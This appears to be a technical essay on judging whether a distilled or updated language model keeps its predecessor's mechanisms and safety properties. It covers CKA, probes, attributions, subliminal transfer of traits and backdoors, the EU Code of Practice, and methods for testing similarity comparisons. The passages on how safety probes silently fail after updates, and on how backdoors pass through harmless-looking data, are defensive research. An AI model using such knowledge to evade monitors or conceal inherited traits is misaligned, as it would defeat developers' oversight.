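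| Student | Task accuracy | CKA between paired heads | Rank correlation of the heads' causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Trained on answers and CKA | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The last column comes from path patching, which replaces the signal passing through one head and measures the effect on the answer. The student was never trained on this measure, so the rise to 0.55 is evidence that its heads had taken on roles more like the teacher's. Training on answers alone made the student more accurate but brought its mechanism only slightly closer to the teacher's. When Wadhwa and colleagues paired the heads at random, the CKA term lowered accuracy to 0.58, so matching the geometry of the wrong heads does harm.

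### Same answer, different reasons

Two models can also give the same answer while relying on different parts of the prompt. A teacher might refuse a request because it asks for help with a murder, while its student refuses because the request contains the word "kill". They would agree on most harmful requests, but the student would also refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, and the teacher would not.

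In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of agreement among eleven language models, using 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. A model's prediction was the log of the ratio between its probabilities for "true" and "false". A sentence's attribution was how much the prediction changed when they removed that sentence alone. They then calculated the share of the variation in one model's values that the other model's values explained, where 1 is perfect agreement.

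For a typical pair of models, agreement was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered agreement in attributions to 0.17. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the gap.

They also compared CKA with agreement in predictions and in attributions across all ten pairs of five open models. CKA correlated strongly with agreement in predictions but negatively with agreement in attributions. Ten overlapping pairs are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the smallest model was an outlier that agreed poorly with all the others. Still, the result shows that a high CKA is not evidence that two models rely on the same parts of a prompt.

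Attention patterns were even more misleading. They typically agreed at 0.90 between open models, yet one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's attributions. The geometry of the final layer may explain why models agree on some measures but not others. Removing a sentence moved two models' final vectors by similar distances (agreement of 0.84), but the angles between those movements and the direction separating "true" from "false" agreed much less (0.20).

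Agreement in predictions can be lower than agreement in attributions. Much of the agreement in predictions comes from both models choosing the same answer. On questions that both models correctly answered "true", agreement was 0.21 for predictions and 0.56 for attributions. A developer should therefore calculate both figures separately for prompts that both models refuse and prompts that both answer.

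None of these models was distilled from another in the study, so a student may agree with its teacher more than these pairs did. The closest case is Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of the same model, which had the highest agreement, at 0.96 for predictions and 0.83 for attributions. The method needs only the probabilities of a few tokens, so a developer could use it to compare a student with a teacher that is available only through an online service.

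### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that do not visibly appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on them. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but does not see the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

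How strongly a trait transfers depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concluded from similar differences that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues give good evidence against this. Large adapters barely acquired the preference at first, but acquired it strongly when a penalty kept their weight changes small. Full fine-tuning also transferred it when given far more data. They suggest that any constraint favouring simple changes strengthens the effect. A developer therefore cannot assume that a small adapter or a cautious training recipe will stop a student from acquiring its teacher's traits.

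One explanation is that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns the same vector because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Traits that steering could not induce, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not transfer. Steering vectors taken from one model were also less useful for predicting another model's outputs, which would explain why a shared starting model matters.

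If this account is right, some tools that developers use to judge fidelity will miss the trait, because a vector added to every input is a mean shift, which CKA and Procrustes similarity ignore. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the change is largely a mean shift. In its experiments, students trained on number sequences encoded the text prompts for an image generator, which then drew the teacher's animal more often. A constant component accounted for much of how far the image representations moved towards the trait. The average activation difference used in fine-tuning audits would retain such a component. The paper also introduces a way to read the trait from a student's weights, which worked for nearly every student, including those whose trait never appeared in the images.

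*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the effect extends beyond favourite animals to backdoors and to a skill, counting the letters in words. The student learned to count from a more skilled copy of the same model, by training on its answers to ordinary instructions. A control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%.

A shared starting model makes transfer more likely but isn't necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects. Feng and colleagues report that in those cases, people and language models can often find faint traces of the trait by reading the data. Number sequences transferred traits only weakly between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that when students were trained with a different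 seed's data order or initial weights, the strength of the teacher's preference explained 12% to 44% of the variation in transfer.

Reading or filtering the training data is therefore weak evidence that a student has not inherited an unwanted trait, especially if it started from the same model as its teacher. Comparing the two models on the training task is no better, because the trait appears in answers about other subjects. The developer has to test the student for the trait, and obvious questions may not be enough. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. A control student trained on outputs from the same teacher without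 the trait also helps.

### Which teacher findings carry over

Each kind of agreement justifies reusing some of the teacher's safety findings, for prompts like those used in the comparison.

| What the developer has shown | What carries over from the teacher | What still needs a test on the student |
|---|---|---|
| The same top answers | Benchmark results based on the most likely answer | Refusal rates when answers are sampled at random |
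| A small KL | Approximate rates of common responses | Rare responses, and every probe |
| A small logit distance, at equal width | The existence of a last-layer probe for concepts that clearly affect the output | The probe's new weights and threshold, and earlier layers |
| High CKA or Procrustes similarity | Findings about the largest differences between inputs, such as language | Low-variance concepts and mean shifts |
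| An accurate new probe | The use of that concept for monitoring, with a new threshold | Whether the student acts on the concept |
| Similar attributions | Explanations of which parts of a prompt drive a decision | The internal mechanism |
| Similar effects from changing matched components | Findings about that mechanism on that task | Other mechanisms and tasks |

Evidence that the teacher lacks a trait carries over least well to the student. Even if tests found no backdoor in the teacher, the student may have acquired one from other training data, and a small average KL divergence between the two models would not rule that out. If the teacher has an unwanted trait, the developer should assume that a student from the same base model may have inherited it, even if the training data looks harmless.

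## Choosing what to ignore for a given decision, and testing the choice

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a developer may be able to skip part of the safety work if it can show that its new model is very similar to an older one. Like the tools in the earlier sections, the Code's definition of similarity ignores some differences.

### Likeness in the EU's Code of Practice

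Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can show they comply with the law by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the law's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

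The Code's chapter on safety applies only to the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to come from about 5 to 15 companies. The full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. For a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
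- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks. The Code allows a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in characteristics such as capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

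A model with this status does not need independent external evaluations for that risk, and the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the status holds for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the safety report update that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The developer must justify its claim that the model has this status in its report to the AI Office.

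The benchmark condition is one-sided, so a weaker successor passes. It also ignores every change inside the model that leaves the scores the same. This is reasonable for a risk that depends mainly on what the model can do, but less reasonable if the developer relies on a monitor to keep the risk low. Suppose a probe blocks malware requests and a model update halves the probe's detection rate, as an update of Mistral's chat model did to another probe. The risk has risen although the benchmark scores have not. If nobody has tested the old probe on the new model, the developer does not know of any difference in its mitigations.

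Other parts of the Code reduce this gap. Developers have to evaluate how well their mitigations work and consider whether that might change. If further training materially changes a model's capabilities or propensities, they have to repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the model. But they may reuse parts of its earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and the Code does not specify how to tell whether an old probe test meets that condition.

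The Code limits gradual drift by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. If any approved model could serve as the reference for the next, ten updates that each raised a score negligibly could add up to a large increase. Read strictly, the Code prevents this, because a model that skipped part of the assessment cannot become a reference.

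None of the three conditions is about activations, so the CKA between a model and its successor, whether high or low, does not determine whether any of them is met.

### Starting from the decision

An analyst comparing activations should first identify the decision that depends on the result, then list whatever will read the activations afterwards, such as an old probe, a new probe, a dictionary or the model's own later layers. The comparison may ignore a change only if whatever reads the activations can adjust to it.

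| Decision | What the reader adjusts to | Loosest suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an old probe and its threshold | Nothing | The probe's scores, with no map |
| Keep an old probe and reset its threshold | A common shift or stretch of the scores | The order of the probe's scores, with no map |
| Keep an old probe after Procrustes alignment | Rotation and mean shift | Activations after centring and rotation |
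| Train a new linear probe | Mean shift and every invertible linear map | Activations after a linear map |
| Approve the model for its behaviour alone | Every internal change that leaves the outputs the same | Outputs |

Several readers may depend on the same layer. A developer might retrain its probe for harmful requests but keep an old one for personal information. A comparison that allows every linear map suits the new probe but is too loose for the old one, so the two probes need separate comparisons.

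### Loosening the comparison step by step

An analyst can allow progressively looser maps and note how much of the difference each one removes, instead of choosing one score. In the four-prompt example, for instance, the original activations are at (±1, ±1). English prompts have a positive first coordinate, and harmless prompts have a positive second coordinate.

Training shrinks the successor's second coordinate to a tenth of its size, turns the result by 30 degrees and adds (3, 0) to every prompt. In another version of the successor, training erases the second coordinate instead of shrinking it. For each kind of map M, the analyst finds the one that brings the successor's activations Y closest to the original activations X and calculates the remaining error,

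‖X − M(Y)‖² / ‖X‖².

Guessing the average original activation for every prompt would give an error of 1. The table also shows how many prompts the old monitor classifies correctly when it reads M(Y). The monitor raises an alarm when the second coordinate is below 0.

| Map allowed | Error, shrunk | Error, erased | Monitor correct, shrunk | Monitor correct, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.05 | 5.13 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
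| Centring | 0.55 | 0.63 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Centring and rotation | 0.41 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Also uniform scaling | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Any linear map, with centring | 0 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Most of the initial error comes from the mean shift. On average, the shift adds 3² = 9 to a prompt's squared distance, and the original activations have a mean squared length of 2, so centring lowers the error by 9/2 = 4.5. The shift doesn't affect this monitor, because it changes only the first coordinate. The turn breaks the monitor by making the successor's second coordinate depend mostly on language, so the monitor flags both French prompts and neither English one.

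The errors for the two successors differ by less than 0.1 in every row before the last. In the last row, the linear map separates them clearly because it can stretch the shrunk coordinate back to its old size but cannot recover an erased one. The monitor's results already differ after the rotation, when it classifies every prompt correctly for the shrunk version but misses both harmful prompts for the erased one. An analyst who only wants to keep this monitor can stop at the rotation row, although the error is still 0.41.

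The maps must run from the successor to the original. A linear map from the original reproduces each successor perfectly, because the original contains everything that successor kept.

### Fitting and testing on different prompts

An error of 0 with four prompts is weak evidence, because the linear map has three adjustable numbers for each coordinate and only four values to match. If the analyst shuffles the original prompts so that they no longer correspond to the successor's, a linear map still fits the shrunk version perfectly for 8 of the 24 possible orders.

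The same thing happens in large layers. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, normally distributed activations and 8,193 prompts in shuffled order, an ordinary linear fit leaves an error of only about 0.5 on the prompts used to fit it. On new prompts, the error is about 2, twice the error from guessing the average.

The analyst should therefore fit each map on one set of prompts and calculate the error on another. The two sets should not share near-copies of the same prompt, since a map could then score well by memorising them. A penalty on large weights also helps, but the analyst must choose its strength without using the test prompts.

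### Floors and ceilings

An error of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what error an unchanged model and an unrelated one would give. In a more realistic version of the example, each of the four points stands for many prompts, and every run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. The analyst fits the maps on half of the prompts and tests them on the rest. Comparing two runs of the original model gives the lowest error to expect, and shuffling the prompts gives the error when they no longer correspond.

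| Map allowed | Original, run twice | Shrunk | Erased | Shrunk, prompts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 5.02 | 5.10 | 5.97 |
| Centring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| Centring and rotation | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Also uniform scaling | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Any linear map, with centring | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

With a linear map, the shrunk version is now 75% of the way from the shuffled result to the repeat run, and the erased version is 50% of the way. Shrinking a coordinate loses information only when there is noise. Here the shrunk version's second coordinate is no larger than the noise, so its error no longer reaches 0. After a rotation, the old monitor classifies 84% of prompts correctly, and a new probe could not do better.

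In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) built a similar scale from real models. They used vowels because phoneticians can measure from a recording how similar two vowels sound. This gave them a known arrangement that did not depend on any of the models. They then used RSA, which compares distances between vowels, to test how closely 27 representations of speech in 15 languages reproduced that arrangement.

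| What they compared with the known arrangement | Typical RSA score |
|---|---|
| The arrangement itself, passed through the same software | 0.99997 |
| Models trained on speech and other audio | 0.900 |
| Simple spectral measurements, with no learning | 0.854 |
| Networks with random weights | 0.502 |
| A model trained on images | 0.330 |

A score of 0.5 might look like moderate agreement, but networks that have learned nothing reach it.

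The scale also makes different scores comparable. The trained models beat the spectral measurements by 0.047 on RSA, 0.029 on CKA and 0.012 on Procrustes similarity, which makes the advantage look about four times as large on RSA as on Procrustes. Khaous and Wisniewski divided each advantage by the distance between the random networks and a perfect match on the same score, and got 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7%.

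Shuffled prompts and unrelated models provide different baselines for a similarity score. Scoring above the shuffled-prompt baseline shows only that the two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, which two unrelated language models would also do. To show that a successor resembles its parent more than it resembles an unrelated model, the analyst needs a baseline from an unrelated model of the same design, trained or untrained. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, two nearly random networks had a higher CKA than a classifier and its fine-tuned successor, so the successor's high score was not evidence that it had preserved anything.

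Running the same model twice on the same text often gives a poor ceiling, because most models produce nearly identical activations both times. A second harmless fine-tune with a different random seed is more informative, because it shows how much ordinary training changes the score. When the comparison uses a dictionary, the analyst should also retrain the dictionary on the unchanged model.

A high reliability ceiling does not rule out a systematic error. Khaous and Wisniewski split their recordings in half and found that the two halves gave almost the same arrangement of vowels, with a median reliability of 0.997. They point out that software that makes the same mistake in both halves would also pass this test.

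### Planting a known change

Floors and ceilings don't show whether a comparison would detect the change that the decision depends on. To find out, the analyst can make that change deliberately and run the comparison again. For a probe that detects harmful requests, this could mean editing the successor's activations to remove the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the noisy example, doing this to the shrunk version raises the error with a linear map from 0.26 to 0.51, so the comparison detects the loss. If the error had hardly changed, a good score on the real successor would not be evidence that it had kept the distinction.

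A planted change can show that a whole type of comparison is unsuitable. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, its activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the analyst shifts them by 1.3 along an old probe's weights. In the earlier example with a strict threshold, a shift of this size raised false alarms from 1% to 15%. But it adds only 1.3² = 1.69 to the mean squared distance. Since the total variance is 4,096, the error with no map rises by 0.0004, which any realistic amount of noise would hide. Running stored harmless prompts through the probe and counting alarms would detect the shift.

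The analyst should also plant a harmless change. If the comparison is meant to ignore rotations, applying a random rotation to the successor's activations should leave the result the same. If the result changes, some step in the software, such as rescaling each coordinate separately, depends on the choice of axes.

A comparison that detects a completely erased direction may still miss one that has lost half its strength. By repeating the test with smaller planted changes, the analyst can find the smallest loss the comparison detects, then check whether a loss too small to detect would affect the decision.

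Planting changes in recorded activations tests only the comparison. To test a whole audit, someone has to train a successor with a known flaw, as AuditBench did, and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

### Benchmarks for similarity scores

Researchers have also tested similarity measures on models whose relationships they know in advance. *ReSi* (2024) applies six tests to 24 measures, using language, image and graph models. It is partly intended to help researchers choose a measure for a given domain, architecture or application, but it does not test different preprocessing or different settings for each measure. Centring determines whether most measures ignore mean shifts, so a developer cannot assume that a measure's *ReSi* results hold with other preprocessing.

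Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether scores can separate families of image models. They compared 35 models from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. A good score, by their standard, is high for two models from the same family and low for two from different families. They summarised this as

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between)),

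where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores within a family and between families.

| Measure | Map it fits between the models | d′ | AUC for telling the two kinds of pair apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | None | 3.95 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | A weighted matching of coordinates | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | A rotation | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | Any linear map | 2.02 | 0.81 |

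Measures that fit a map separated the families less well when the map was less tightly constrained. Wu and colleagues suggest that the constraints filter out incidental variation and keep what distinguishes the families.

Linear maps can still be useful for comparing a model with its successor. In the four-prompt example, only the linear map's error clearly separated a shrunk concept from an erased one. A linear map removes much of what makes families look different, which makes it worse for sorting models but better for finding out whether a new probe could still read a concept. Sorting matters less here because a model and its successor usually belong to the same family. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes models from one family should be more alike, although models from different families sometimes develop similar representations.

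### Does the choice of score matter less than the choice of prompts?

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have spent a decade choosing between scores when other choices matter more. RSA, CKA and Procrustes similarity all start from a fixed set of inputs, which may be single prompts or groups of them. Researchers have to decide which inputs to include and how to group them before they calculate a score, so the score's invariances cannot correct a bad choice.

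In a test on English vowels, the result depended much more on which vowel categories were chosen than on how many. Two analysts who each picked five categories at random would find advantages for the trained models that differed by 0.146 on average, while the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Going from 5 to 28 categories changed the advantage by only 0.005.

Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, and those of the six strongest by 0.03, so coarse categories made weak models look better than they were. The cut-off for excluding very short recordings also affected the results. In Polish, the only language where the trained models did worse than the spectral measurements, changing the cut-off moved their deficit from 0.047 to 0.002.

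The argument applies to safety comparisons. Suppose an analyst compares the four-prompt model with its successors on harmless prompts only. The second coordinate is then the same for every prompt, so centring removes it. After a rotation, the error is 0 for both the shrunk and the erased version, and no looser map or other score computed from those centred activations could reveal the loss. Grouping prompts can also hide a loss. If the analyst averages the activations of all harmful prompts before comparing, a successor that no longer recognises requests for malware could look unchanged as long as it still recognises other kinds of harmful request.

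The choice of score may still matter. All three scores in the main comparison ignore rotations. Khaous and Wisniewski did not include one that compares fixed coordinates or one that ignores every invertible linear map, so they left out the choices that most often change the result for a successor. The score also had some large effects in their own results. On English recordings, the RSA and Procrustes rankings of the trained models and spectral measurements had a correlation of only 0.64, while rankings from two random sets of 14 vowel categories had a correlation of 0.84. Changing how they measured distance reversed the verdict in four of five configurations. They conclude that for sets of typical size, the choice of categories affects the size of an advantage more than the choice of score does, but affects the ranking less. They limit the scope of their figures to vowels in multilingual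 speech.

A comparison needs both the right prompts and the right score. With all four prompts, CKA with the original is 0.714 for the shrunk version and 0.707 for the erased one, so CKA barely distinguishes the two versions even with the right prompts. With harmless prompts only, the linear map also fails to tell them apart. The analyst should choose the prompts and the score before looking at the results, and the prompts should vary in whatever the decision depends on. For a monitor of harmful requests, that means harmful and harmless prompts in every language and format that users will send.

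### Reporting every step

An analyst who tries five maps, several layers and a few sets of prompts can usually find a combination that makes the successor look unchanged. Khaous and Wisniewski found a mild form of this problem in the common practice of reporting each model at its best layer, which favours models with more layers because they have more chances to score well. When they compared models at the same relative depth instead, none of the 32 comparisons they checked held up. Choosing the best layer had produced 46% of the typical advantage. A distilled student often has fewer layers than its teacher, so picking the best layer in each would make the teacher look better than it is.

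A report that lets others judge the comparison would include:

- the decision, and everything that will read the activations
- the prompts by category, the rule for excluding any, and the result under a different rule
- the layer and token position, and how the analyst chose them
- every preprocessing step, including centring and rescaling
- the error on new prompts under each map, including the maps that gave unwelcome results
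- the floor, the ceiling and the smallest planted change that the comparison detected.

Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing categories individually, because no summary they tried could replace the list. They also tested whether an analyst could predict how much an exclusion rule changes the comparison from how unevenly it removes the different categories. This did not work, so the analyst has to vary the rule and recalculate the result.

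The EU's Code already requires similar detail for model evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, developers must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, report all results that help explain the risk, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If a developer compares activations to argue that a successor is similarly safe, the AI Office could reasonably ask for the same detail about that comparison.
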